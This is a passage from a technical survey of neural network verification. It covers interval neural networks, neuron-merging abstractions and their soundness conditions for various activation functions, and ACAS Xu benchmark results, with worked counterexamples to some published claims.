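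ACAS Xu is also easier than its 300 neurons suggest because it has only five inputs, so splitting the input set works well. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows how much the position of the cut matters. Its example computes the larger of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). Linear bounds give the output range [0, 1.5]. Repeatedly halving the ranges of x and y never lowers the upper end to 1, because one piece always contains the corner where both are 1. A single diagonal cut along x = y fixes the sign of y − x on each side and gives exactly [0, 1].

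Their tool, DCut, makes such cuts automatically. It finished 90.62% of its ACAS Xu checks in under 10 seconds, and the slowest took 145.65 seconds. Compared with ReluVal, an older tool that only halves the ranges of single inputs, DCut needed fewer pieces in 93.53% of the checks, but it was faster in only 11.58% because it has to solve small linear programs to place each cut.

A series of yes-or-no checks can find an output range. If the tool proves that an output never exceeds 1,000, the next check can try 500, and so on. Twenty checks reduce the uncertainty about one end of the range by a factor of about a million, although checks close to the true end are usually the hardest.

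Larger networks still cause difficulties. The best tool in the competition solved 38 of 60 robustness checks for image classifiers, a set the organisers selected to include hard cases. A smaller replacement network could help there, but none of the 13 tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce mentions merging neurons. The tools also take ordinary networks as input, so an INN needs either its own method or a translation into ordinary networks.

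### Interval star sets

In 2023, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, in *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, proposed a method made for INNs. It starts from star sets, a common way to store all the values that a layer can have. A star set contains the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a fixed centre, v₁ to vₘ are fixed vectors, and the numbers α₁ to αₘ can vary within a list of linear constraints. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes c and the vectors but leaves the α's alone. All neurons therefore stay linked to the same input, and a difference such as x − x cancels. In an interval star set, the entries of c and of the vectors are intervals, and the α's must be non-negative.

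For a box of inputs, the centre is the box's lowest corner, and each α measures how far one input lies above it. This is a shift like the one described above, so negative inputs cause no error. At every layer, the method uses interval arithmetic to multiply the centre and the vectors by the weight intervals, and adds the bias intervals to the centre. It then applies ReLU to one neuron at a time. If the neuron's sum can have either sign, the method splits the set in two, leaves the sum unchanged in one part and replaces it with 0 in the other. It uses a linear program to find empty parts and discards them.

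On the merged network with p and q, the method gives the same range as the MILP. The only α is x itself, so p is [1, 1.1] · α and q is [3, 3.2] · α. The output is [−4.4, −2.76] · α, which gives the range [−4.4, 0].

Interval star sets are generally less precise than the MILP because they track the input but not the choice of weights. For example, the earlier INN computes h = ReLU([0, 1] · x), copies h to a and b, and outputs a − b. For the input x = 1, the MILP gives 0 as the only possible output because it has a single variable for h. The interval star set stores [0, 1] separately for a and b, so it gives the range [−1, 1].

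The ReLU step can lose precision too, although Bondalakunta and Prabhakar describe it as exact. Consider h = ReLU([−1, 1] · x) with x = 1, whose true range is [0, 1]. In the part for non-negative sums, the method constrains only the α's, to ensure that some choice of weights gives a non-negative sum, and leaves the interval at [−1, 1] instead of cutting it to [0, 1]. The result is sound because it contains all the correct values, but it also includes negative values that ReLU can never produce and is twice as wide as necessary. This loss is likely to be common in merged networks, because merging often produces weight intervals that contain both negative and positive values.

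Bondalakunta and Prabhakar measured solving times but not the widths of the ranges. Their first test used random INNs with two inputs between 0.5 and 1, two outputs, and weights and biases between −1 and 1. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Interval star sets | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 1.311 | 0.291 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.283 | no result |
| 20 | 50 | 10.048 | no result |

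The MILP was more than four times faster on the only one of the three networks it could handle. On the other two, the solver reported that the problem had no finite bound, which Bondalakunta and Prabhakar attribute to the large constants in the encoding. These constants can become very large. As a rough estimate, if the average absolute weight is 0.5, a layer of 20 neurons can multiply the bound on the values by about 10, and 20 such layers can multiply it by about 10²⁰. With 50 neurons per layer, the factor is about 25 per layer and 10²⁸ over 20 layers.

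Their second test used three ACAS Xu networks. They turned each one into an INN by perturbing every weight and bias by 0.00001. The table again gives the times in seconds and the number of star sets remaining at the output.

| Network | Time with MILP | Time with interval star sets | Star sets at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_9 | 320.9 | 36.3 | 36 |
| 3_7 | 583.8 | 113.6 | 151 |
| 5_7 | 595.2 | 91.6 | 378 |

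Interval star sets were 5 to 9 times faster here. The MILP finished within ten minutes on networks with all 300 hidden neurons, which Gurobi had failed to do in 2019. The small input set is a likely reason. One input was fixed and the others varied by at most 0.05, so most neurons probably kept the same sign throughout. The number of star sets can double at every neuron, which would give 2³⁰⁰ in the worst case, but at most 378 remained.

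Neither test used a merged network, and merging produces much wider intervals. If two source neurons have weights 0.1 and 0.2 to the next neuron, merging them gives the interval [0.2, 0.4], whose width of 0.2 is 20,000 times the perturbation of 0.00001. Wide intervals leave more signs undecided, which causes more splits, and they increase both losses of precision. But a merged network has fewer neurons to split, so its solving time could be shorter or longer than in these tests. All the inputs in both tests were non-negative, so the tests could not reveal the error in the MILP encoding.

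### Replacing the INN with two ordinary networks

Lal and Prabhakar tried to avoid special methods for INNs. They build one ordinary network from the lower ends of all the weight and bias intervals and another from the upper ends, and in both they multiply the weights by the stored group sizes. They then compute the outputs of both networks with ordinary star sets and combine the results. According to their theorem, for non-negative inputs, an INN can produce a value exactly when the value lies between the outputs of these two networks. If an input is negative, they swap its lower and upper weights in the first layer.

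This theorem is false. Take the INN

h₁ = ReLU([1, 2] · x), h₂ = ReLU([1, 2] · x)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 3

with x = 1. The two hidden neurons have separate weights, so h₁ and h₂ can each be anything from 1 to 2, and y can be anything from 2 to 4. In the lower-weight network, both hidden neurons are 1, so y = 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. In the upper-weight network, both are 2, and y = 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. The method returns the single value 3 and misses the rest of the range.

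The theorem fails here because h₂ has a negative weight. The lowest output therefore requires a low h₁ and a high h₂, but the lower-weight network makes both low. The theorem would hold if no weight after the first layer could be negative, since lower hidden values would then always lead to lower sums, but ACAS Xu networks have weights of both signs in every layer.

The missing values can include outputs of the original network. The INN above can come from merging six hidden neurons in two groups of three. In the first group, the incoming weights are 1, 2 and 2, and each outgoing weight is 1/3. In the second, the incoming weights are 1, 1 and 2, and each outgoing weight is −1/3. For x = 1, the original output is

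5/3 − 4/3 + 3 = 10/3,

or about 3.33. Merging gives both groups the incoming weight [1, 2] and multiplies the outgoing weights by three, to 1 and −1, which is exactly the INN in the example. The lower-weight and upper-weight networks still return 3. They would therefore "prove" that the output never exceeds 3.2, which the original network violates.

Because the reduction can miss outputs, it can't prove any safety property of a network with negative weights. This includes the ACAS Xu requirement that Lal and Prabhakar report proving with groups of two. Missing outputs may also explain why some of their ranges for the TORA controller did not contain the original network's ranges.

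The very large outputs of the lower-weight and upper-weight networks are still informative. Both networks are instances of the INN, since each takes one number from every interval, so the merged network can produce any output that an exact analysis finds for either of them. If such an output is above the safety threshold, the merged network is too coarse to prove the requirement with any solver. Its exact range can extend even beyond the outputs of these two networks.

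In a correct translation, the lower and upper values must influence each other. We can replace each merged neuron with two ordinary neurons, one for its lowest value l and one for its highest value u. In the next layer, the neuron for the lowest value receives w_min · l if w_min is non-negative and w_min · u if it is negative. The neuron for the highest value receives w_max · u if w_max is non-negative and w_max · l if it is negative. In the example with x = 1, both hidden neurons have l = 1 and u = 2, so the two outputs are 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, which give the correct range.

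This translation is sound if we first shift the inputs so that none is negative. Existing verifiers can handle the resulting network because all its weights are single numbers. Like interval star sets, the translation tracks the input but not the choice of weights, so it also gives [−1, 1] for the difference between two copies of the same uncertain neuron. It also doubles the number of neurons, so merging in groups of two leaves the network as large as the original. Merging can reduce the size only with larger groups, which produce wider intervals.

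## Why the activation function must keep one sign

The soundness proof for merged networks relies on ReLU never producing a negative value. Other common activation functions can produce negative values, including tanh and leaky ReLU, which outputs a fraction of each negative sum instead of zero. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal expected their merging rule to extend to other activation functions "in a straightforward manner", but with functions that take both signs, the merged network can miss outputs of the original.

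### Where the averaging argument fails

In the proof, the merged neuron takes the average of its group's n values, and a single weight has to turn this average into the group's contribution to the next neuron. The required weight is

w = n · (c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ), with cᵢ = vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₙ).

The shares cᵢ add up to 1. If no value is negative, each share lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of the original weights, and w lies in the merged interval. With mixed signs, some shares are negative and others can be far above 1. For the values 1 and −0.9, the shares are 10 and −9. If the outgoing weights are 1 and 0, the required weight is 20, but the merged interval is [0, 2]. The closer the values are to cancelling, the larger the required weight. For the values 1 and −1, the average is 0 but the contribution is still 1, so no weight can reproduce it.

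The shares also lie between 0 and 1 if all the values are negative, so the argument holds whenever the values within a group have the same sign for a given input. It also holds for values with different signs if the outgoing weights all equal w, because the contribution is then n · w times the average.

The merged network may still be sound when the proof fails, because the merged neuron can take values other than the average. For the values 1 and −1 above, it could take the value 1 with weight 1, which gives the correct contribution. But a merged neuron usually feeds several neurons and must have the same value for all of them.

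### The leaky ReLU example

Sotoudeh and Thakur show the failure on the small network with three outputs from the soundness proof, using leaky ReLU instead of ReLU. Their leaky ReLU, written φ here, halves negative numbers:

φ(z) = z if z ≥ 0, and φ(z) = 0.5z if z < 0

h₁ = φ(x), h₂ = φ(−x)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁, y₃ = h₂

For x = 1, the hidden values are 1 and −0.5, so the outputs are (0.5, 1, −0.5). Merging the two hidden neurons gives

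m = φ([−1, 1] · x)

y₁ = 2m, y₂ = [0, 2] · m, y₃ = [0, 2] · m.

None of the outgoing weights can be negative, so any nonzero output has the same sign as m. No instance can therefore give y₂ = 1 and y₃ = −0.5 together, so the merged network is unsound.

A smaller slope reduces the error but does not remove it. With a slope of 0.01, a common choice, the original network outputs (0.99, 1, −0.01), which the merged network still can't produce.

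### A false bound on a single output

In this example, the merged network can produce each of the three output values separately, but not all three together. The merged neuron can take any value from −0.5 to 1, so each output ranges over [−1, 2], which contains 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

The merged network can copy h₁ alone, using the incoming weight 1 and the outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0, which gives (2, 2, 0). It can also copy h₂ alone, which gives (−1, 0, −1). The original output is halfway between these two. More generally, if only the last hidden layer is merged and the output neurons have no activation function, the original output is always an average of outputs that the merged network can produce. An average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged, so bounds on single outputs remain valid.

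This protection disappears when another layer with an activation function follows. Consider

h₁ = φ(x), h₂ = φ(−x)

k₁ = φ(1 − h₁), k₂ = φ(1 + 2h₂)

y = −k₁ − k₂

with x between 0 and 1. Here h₁ = x and h₂ = −0.5x, so k₁ and k₂ both equal 1 − x. The output is 2x − 2, and the true range is [−2, 0]. Merging only h₁ and h₂ gives

m = φ([−1, 1] · x)

k₁ = φ(1 + [−2, 0] · m), k₂ = φ(1 + [0, 4] · m).

The output y can reach 0 only if k₁ + k₂ is 0 or less. If m is not negative, k₂ is at least 1 and k₁ is at least φ(1 − 2) = −0.5. If m is negative, k₁ is at least 1 and k₂ is at least −0.5, because m is never less than −0.5. In both cases k₁ + k₂ is at least 0.5, so y is at most −0.5.

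The exact range of the merged network is [−6, −0.5]. A solver would therefore produce a false proof that the original network's output always stays below −0.4, although that network outputs 0 at x = 1.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that merging is sound for every network and every partition if each activation function meets two conditions. Its values must never be negative, and it must have what they call the weakened intermediate value property. For any numbers a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, the function f has to take the value

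(f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ)) / n

somewhere between a₁ and aₙ. The merged neuron needs this property to reach its group's average. Every continuous function has it, because a continuous function takes every value between its smallest and largest. Some discontinuous functions have it too. Sotoudeh and Thakur construct one whose values on every open interval are exactly the rational numbers. It skips √2, but an average of rational numbers is always rational, so it never skips an average.

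They also prove that both conditions are needed. If an activation function takes both positive and negative values, then for some network and partition, the merged network misses an output of the original. The proof uses a network with two hidden neurons and outputs f(p · x) and f(q · x), where the activation function f is negative at p and positive at q. At x = 1, the outputs have opposite signs. After merging, each output is a weight from [0, 2] times the same merged value, so the two outputs can't have opposite signs. For tanh, with p = −1 and q = 1, the original outputs at x = 1 are about −0.76 and 0.76.

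For continuous activation functions, merging is therefore sound for all networks and partitions if the function never takes both positive and negative values, and otherwise it fails for some of them. The averaging argument also works for functions that are never positive. Output neurons can have any activation function or none, because they are never merged.

A jump in the activation function can break soundness even if the function is never negative. Sotoudeh and Thakur's example is a threshold function that keeps numbers of at least 1 and replaces all others with 0. In the network with three outputs, x = 1 then gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so y₁ = 1. The merged neuron's sum lies in [−1, 1], so its value m is 0 or 1. The merged network therefore gives y₁ = 2m, which is 0 or 2 and cannot equal the original output of 1.

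The missing value 1 lies between 0 and 2, so a bound on y₁ alone would still hold. But suppose that the network continues with ReLU neurons and computes

z = ReLU(y₁) − 2 · ReLU(y₁ − 1).

The original network gives z = 1, but the merged network gives 0 in both cases, so a solver would return 0 as the only possible value of z for this input.

Sotoudeh and Thakur fill the gap by allowing the threshold function to take any value from 0 to 1 at the jump. The merged neuron can then take the value 0.5 when its sum is exactly 1, which gives y₁ = 1. They consider the case mainly theoretical because almost all common activation functions are continuous.

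### More precise sets of weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur's framework can describe the weights of a merged network with intervals, octagons or polyhedra. An interval limits each weight separately, an octagon can also limit the sum or difference of two weights, and a polyhedron can impose any linear constraints.

In the leaky ReLU example, merging allows the outgoing weights (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and all mixtures of the two, so the weights to y₂ and y₃ always add up to 2. Intervals lose this relation, but octagons and polyhedra keep it, so with them every instance satisfies y₁ = y₂ + y₃, as the original network does.

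The extra precision of octagons can't restore soundness. A more precise description of the weights only removes instances that intervals allow, so if no instance of the INN gives the original output, no instance of the octagon version does either. Sotoudeh and Thakur's negative results therefore hold for every description of the weights that is at least as precise as intervals. The difficulty comes from replacing several values with one.

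### The claim for all continuous functions

Lal and Prabhakar state that their annotated version of the merging rule is sound for any continuous activation function, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. Their paper does not prove this theorem. It appeared three years after Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper and does not cite it.

The leaky ReLU example refutes the claim. In the annotated network, the merged neuron stores the number 2, and its outgoing weights are the plain hulls [1, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. According to the theorem, an instance should reproduce the original outputs when the merged neuron has the average value of its group, which is 0.25 for x = 1. The next layer receives 2 · 0.25 = 0.5 times each weight. To give y₂ = 1 and y₃ = −0.5, the weights would have to be 2 and −1, but both must lie in [0, 1]. No other value of the merged neuron helps, because weights in [0, 1] cannot give y₂ and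 y₃ opposite signs.

When Lal and Prabhakar replaced the INN with two ordinary networks, they required all the inputs of a neuron to have the same sign and relied on ReLU to ensure this in the hidden layers. The merging step needs a similar condition. Their ACAS Xu networks use ReLU, so the mistake about continuous functions did not affect those results.

### Interval propagation stays sound

Interval propagation through a merged network is sound for values of any sign. The proof requires only that the merged neuron's interval contain the value of every neuron in the group, so it doesn't need averages.

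Suppose that this is true for a group of n neurons, and call the merged neuron's interval V. Let W be the hull of the weights from the group to the next neurons, before multiplication by the group size. Each product wᵢvᵢ then lies in the interval W · V. A sum of n numbers from one interval lies in n times that interval, so

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ lies in n · (W · V) = (n · W) · V.

Interval propagation computes the right-hand side from the merged weight. Adding the contributions of all groups and the hull of the biases gives an interval that contains the input sum of each neuron in the receiving group. Applying the activation function to this whole interval gives a result that contains the outputs of all these neurons, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

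In the leaky ReLU example, interval propagation lets each output take any value in [−1, 2] independently of the others, so (0.5, 1, −0.5) is included. In the network with k₁ and k₂, interval propagation gives the range [−7, 1], which contains the true range of [−2, 0].

But this doesn't make merging useful for such networks. Interval propagation on the original network with k₁ and k₂ gives [0, 1] for both neurons and therefore exactly [−2, 0] for the output. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) proves that interval propagation is inclusion monotonic, meaning that narrower input intervals never widen the output interval. Narrower weight intervals never widen it either, so merging can never improve the result, just as in ReLU networks.

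Merging also saves little work. Interval propagation on a complete ACAS Xu network needs only about 13,000 interval multiplications, one for each weight, and computing the hulls for merging requires reading the same weights.

Merging is worthwhile only with a more computationally demanding method that works on instances, such as the MILP. The MILP is more precise because each merged neuron passes a single value to the whole next layer, but this shared value is also why the merged network misses outputs when the activation function takes both signs.

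Other merging rules that use intervals do not need the sign condition. Ladner and Althoff bound the values of the neurons they merge, then add the possible error to the next layer's biases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also uses interval bounds that enclose the merged neurons. Like interval propagation, these rules require only that each neuron's value lie within its bounds.

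### Shifting the activation function

Sotoudeh and Thakur also give a way to keep the original merging rule. If the hidden values never fall below −s for the inputs of interest, adding s to every hidden value makes them all non-negative. The biases of the next layer then subtract the added amount again. If a neuron has the incoming weights w₁ to wₙ and the bias b, its new bias is

b − s · (w₁ + … + wₙ).

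The modified network computes the same outputs as before on those inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur use networks without separate biases, so they instead add one neuron with a constant value to each layer.

For inputs between −1 and 1, the hidden values in the leaky ReLU example are never below −0.5, so a shift of 0.5 is enough. The network becomes

h₁ = φ(x) + 0.5, h₂ = φ(−x) + 0.5

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ − 1, y₂ = h₁ − 0.5, y₃ = h₂ − 0.5

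and merging the hidden neurons gives

m = φ([−1, 1] · x) + 0.5

y₁ = 2m − 1, y₂ = [0, 2] · m − 0.5, y₃ = [0, 2] · m − 0.5.

For x = 1, the shifted hidden values are 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75. The merged neuron takes this value when its incoming weight is 0.25. With outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0, the outputs are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, as in the original network. The bias now makes the third output negative, so the merged value no longer has to be negative.

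The shifted activation function also replaces any remaining negative result with 0. The original network never produces a negative result on the chosen inputs, but some instances of the merged network might, because a merged neuron can combine the most extreme weights of several neurons. The MILP encoding requires non-negative values, so this replacement keeps it valid.

The shift s must be large enough for every input in the set. For tanh, s = 1 always works. For leaky ReLU, the lowest value depends on the inputs and the earlier layers, so choosing s requires a lower bound, which interval propagation on the original network can provide.

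### What the shift costs

Shifting makes the range wider. Let m be the merged neuron's value before the shift, and suppose the group's weights to the next neuron run from w_min to w_max. After the shift, the group's contribution is

W · (m + s) − s · (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where W can be any number from n · w_min to n · w_max. The subtracted part is a fixed number, so for a given m, the width is

n · (m + s) · (w_max − w_min).

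Without the shift, a non-negative m would give a width of n · m · (w_max − w_min). The shift therefore adds

n · s · (w_max − w_min).

In the example, the two weights to y₂ are 1 and 0, so the extra width is 2 · 0.5 · 1 = 1. For x = 0, all the hidden values and outputs of the original network are 0, but the merged neuron has the value 0.5 after the shift, so y₂ can be anything in [−0.5, 0.5] in the merged network. In a ReLU network, a merged neuron with the value 0 contributes exactly 0.

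Shifting tanh so that it keeps one sign can lose so much precision that the merged network provides no information. Suppose a layer of 50 tanh neurons has outgoing weights from −0.5 to 0.5 that add up to 0. For an input at which all 50 values are 0, the true contribution is 0. After a shift of 1, the merged neuron has an average value of 1, and its contribution can be anything in 50 · [−0.5, 0.5] = [−25, 25]. This range adds no information because tanh values lie between −1 and 1, so the contribution of these neurons is within [−25, 25] for every input.

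As with shifted inputs, the merged biases in the next layer can become wider or narrower. If two receiving neurons have equal biases and their incoming weights add up to 3 and −1 respectively, a shift of 1 moves their biases 4 apart.

A smaller shift adds proportionally less width. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same constant for the whole network and note that soundness does not require it to be tight, but it should be as small as possible for precision. Each group can have its own shift, based on the lowest value any of its neurons can take on the input set. If the values in the tanh group never fall below −0.1, a shift of 0.1 is enough, and the extra width drops from 50 to 5. Groups whose neurons always have the same sign as one another need no shift, although the MILP has to swap the ends of the weight intervals where the values are negative.

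For leaky ReLU, there is another repair that needs no shift. The function can be written with two ordinary ReLU neurons:

φ(z) = ReLU(z) − 0.5 · ReLU(−z)

With p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), the network with three outputs becomes

y₁ = 0.5p + 0.5q, y₂ = p − 0.5q, y₃ = −0.5p + q.

Merging p and q gives m = ReLU([−1, 1] · x). The first output is then y₁ = m, and the other two are both [−1, 2] · m. For x = 1, choosing m = 0.5 and the weights 2 and −1 reproduces the original outputs (0.5, 1, −0.5).

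This version is sound for all inputs, not just those between −1 and 1, and at x = 0 it gives exactly 0 for every output. In general, it doubles the number of neurons before merging, but the number of groups can stay the same.

For the network with k₁ and k₂, shifting h₁ and h₂ by 0.5 before merging them gives the range [−7.5, 0.75], and rewriting them with ReLU neurons gives [−7, 1]. Both ranges are sound, unlike the [−6, −0.5] from merging the leaky ReLU neurons directly, but about four times as wide as the true range. Interval propagation on the original network is exact here and takes far less work.

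### Common activation functions

The table shows how much width the shift adds for several activation functions in a group of ten neurons whose outgoing weights range from −0.2 to 0.2. In the formula for GELU, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The added width for leaky ReLU is based on the assumption that no weighted sum is below −10.

| Activation function | Formula | Lower limit of its values | Extra width |
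|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | z or 0.01z | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.17 | 0.68 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.28 | 1.12 |
| Tanh | (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) | −1 | 4 |

Sigmoid needs no shift, but a merged sigmoid neuron always has an uncertainty like the one a shift creates, because sigmoid equals 0.5 when the weighted sum is 0. Shifted tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, because tanh(z) + 1 = 2 · sigmoid(2z).

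GELU and SiLU go only slightly below zero and have no upper limit, so the shift matters less when the hidden values are large. Both functions fall before they rise. This affects interval propagation but not the averaging argument, which requires only continuity. For increasing functions such as sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, the values at the two ends of an interval bound the output. For SiLU on [−2, 0], the ends give −0.24 and 0, but the function falls to −0.28 in between.

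A sound merged network still needs a solver that can handle its activation function. A MILP can represent shifted leaky ReLU exactly because the function is piecewise linear. With the cut-off at 0, it has three pieces instead of two, so each neuron needs more than one binary variable. Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU are curved, so a MILP can only approximate them. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions* notes that most verification methods are limited to ReLU networks, though some extend to sigmoid and tanh by enclosing the curve between simpler bounds. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also expected INNs with other activation functions to need new methods of analysis.

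Some operations don't fit the merging rule because they combine several neurons instead of acting on each one separately. Max-pooling, which image classifiers use to shrink a layer, outputs the largest of several values. Suppose two neurons have the values 0 and 4, and the next layer computes both their maximum and their sum. Both results are 4. A merged neuron with value m would give m for the maximum and 2m for the sum, and no m makes both equal to 4. A shift can't help because none of the values is negative.

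Max-pooling can be rewritten with ReLU neurons, since Bollig's small network computes the larger of two numbers. Finding the largest of four numbers takes three such comparisons in two steps, and each comparison uses three hidden neurons. The merging rule applies to the resulting network, although each max-pooling operation of four numbers adds nine neurons.

Softmax divides the exponential of each value in a layer by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. It is continuous and never negative, but each result depends on every neuron in the layer. If three neurons all have the value 0, softmax gives each of them 1/3. Merging two of them leaves two neurons with the value 0, and softmax gives each 1/2. The merged network multiplies the merged neuron's result by 2, the size of its group, so it computes the total as 2 · 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5 instead of 1.

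An analysis can leave out the softmax at the end of a classifier and compare the scores directly, because softmax preserves their order. In a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, softmax also occurs inside the hidden layers, and the network multiplies the softmax results by other computed values. Neither operation is a weighted sum with fixed weights followed by a function of one number, so the soundness theorem doesn't cover them.

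## Merging rules that give tighter bounds

An INN's output interval has to contain the original network's exact output, which forces its weight intervals to be wide. If we only need an upper bound on one output, an ordinary network is enough, as long as its output is never lower than the original's. Elboher and colleagues build such a network by merging neurons according to their effect on the output.

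### Merging by sign and direction of effect

In the four-neuron network, y = h₁ + 1.2h₂ − h₃ − 0.9h₄, raising h₁ or h₂ raises the output, while raising h₃ or h₄ lowers it. An upper bound on y can therefore overestimate h₁ and h₂ and underestimate h₃ and h₄. If raising the neurons of a group raises the output, the merged neuron takes the largest of their incoming weights. If it lowers the output, the merged neuron takes the smallest. The outgoing weight is always the sum of the original ones. For the groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, this gives

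p = ReLU(1.1x), q = ReLU(3x)

y_high = 2.2p − 1.9q = 2.42x − 5.7x = −3.28x.

A lower bound needs another merged network, in which the largest and smallest weights swap roles:

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(3.2x)

y_low = 2.2p − 1.9q = 2.2x − 6.08x = −3.88x.

The true output is −3.56x, and the output of the INN with the same groups ranges from −4.4x to −2.76x. The gap between the bounds shrinks from 1.64x to 0.6x.

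Adding the outgoing weights gives a tighter bound because each neuron keeps its own weight. At x = 1, the INN's upper bound on the contribution of the group {h₁, h₂} is 2 · 1.2 · 1.1 = 2.64, as if both neurons had the outgoing weight 1.2. Adding the weights lowers this bound to (1 + 1.2) · 1.1 = 2.42. The remaining error comes only from the incoming weights, so the merge is exact if both neurons always have the same value.

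An INN can't use the sum, because its merged neuron sends one value to several neurons and has to be exactly right for all of them. Suppose that y₁ = h₁ + 3h₂ and y₂ = 3h₁ + h₂. For h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, the outputs are 1 and 3. With summed weights, a merged neuron m would give 4m for both. A bound is easier to satisfy. If none of the weights w₁, …, wₙ is negative, and v_max is the largest value in the group, then

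w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ ≤ (w₁ + … + wₙ) · v_max.

This holds for every receiving neuron at once, so all of them get at least their correct total. But an excess is only safe if it pushes the output up by every route. Consider

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(2x)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

y = k₁ − 2k₂

with x ≥ 0. Both k₁ and k₂ equal 3x, so y = −3x. Merging h₁ and h₂ with the larger incoming weight raises k₁ and k₂ to 4x and gives y = −4x, which is below the true output and therefore not an upper bound.

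Elboher and colleagues avoid this by splitting neurons before merging any. Working backwards from the output, they replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive weights to neurons that raise the output, and another keeps the positive weights to neurons that lower it. Two more copies divide the negative weights the same way. The network still computes the same function, but each copy affects the output in only one direction. The method merges only copies of the same kind, so a fully merged layer has at most four neurons. An ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200 before merging reduces it to as few as 24.

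But the copies can lose precision. In the example above, the copies that lead to k₁ merge with the larger incoming weight, so k₁ = 4x, and those that lead to k₂ merge with the smaller one, so k₂ = 2x. The upper bound on y is then 4x − 2 · 2x = 0. The INN has a single merged neuron m between x and 2x, so y = 2m − 4m = −2m. This gives an upper bound of −2x, which is closer to the true value of −3x. Summed weights are tighter when outgoing weights differ in size, but an INN can be tighter when a neuron's effects on the output partly cancel.

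*Abstraction and Refinement* sorts neurons only by whether they raise or lower the output. A neuron can raise the output through a positive weight to a neuron that raises it or a negative weight to one that lowers it. A neuron with both kinds of weight needs no further split, because both have the same effect on the output. Two copies of each neuron are therefore enough, or 600 in total for ACAS Xu.

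Both methods produce ordinary networks, which existing solvers can handle directly. But each network bounds only one end of one output's range, so bounding the ranges of the five ACAS Xu scores takes ten networks, whereas a single INN covers them all. For a requirement that compares several outputs, Elboher and colleagues add a few neurons that turn it into a bound on one number. For example, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃.

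### The order in which layers merge

Elboher and colleagues note that the order of merges within a group doesn't affect the result, since sums and maxima don't depend on order. The order in which layers are merged does matter, because a weight between two merged groups combines a sum over the sending neurons with a maximum over the receiving ones (or a minimum, if the receiving neurons lower the output). In the maximum case, merging the senders first gives the largest of several sums, while merging the receivers first gives a sum of several maxima, which is never smaller.

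The merging order greatly affects the upper bound for the network that copies its input through six layers of 50 neurons. The weights into each neuron add up to 1, so merging from the first hidden layer to the last makes every merged weight 1. The upper bound for inputs between 0 and 1 is then 1. Merging from the last layer to the first makes each of the five weights between hidden layers 50, because every neuron has a weight of 1 to some neuron in the next layer. The upper bound is then 50⁵ = 312,500,000, the same as for the INN. Both orders are sound, and the method allows either.

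### Refinement and experiments

When the solver returns a spurious counterexample, Elboher and colleagues look for an original neuron that the merged network represents badly. For each neuron and each of its incoming weights, they calculate

|original weight − merged weight| · |original value − merged value|,

using the values at the counterexample. They then separate the neuron with the highest score from its group. In their example, three neurons have incoming weights of 1, 4 and 2 from an input that equals 1, while the other input is 0. The merged neuron has a weight of 4 and a value of 4. The scores are 3 · 3 = 9, 0 and 2 · 2 = 4, so the first neuron leaves the group.

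They tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks using the exact verifier Marabou, with a time limit of 20 hours per check. The median times in the table cover only the checks that Marabou solved both with and without merging.

| Checks | Solved without merging | Solved with merging | Median time without merging | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 checks of two safety properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
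| 900 robustness checks | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

The robustness checks tested whether changing the inputs by at most 0.1 could make the second-best advice overtake the best. Merging made most of these checks far faster but left 88 more unsolved. A coarse network is often enough when the requirement holds by a wide margin. When a coarse network isn't enough, the method has to run the solver repeatedly on larger and larger networks.

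On the safety properties, the merged network that settled a check had an average of 385 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original, so the speed-up didn't come from a smaller network. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the merged network was easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged. In the robustness checks, it had an average of 104.4 neurons. Merging as far as possible at the start was almost always faster than stopping early, though they had expected the opposite.

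*Abstraction and Refinement* describes a method that merges neurons and can also use bounds on their values to delete them. The method records which steps depend on which, because undoing merges and deletions in an arbitrary order can make the network unsound. The paper reports reductions in verification time of up to 86.3% with Marabou and 78.0% with Planet, another exact verifier. None of these figures measures the width of an output range. They also depend on the speed of the solver, and current tools solve standard ACAS Xu checks in seconds without merging.

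### Merging by computed bounds

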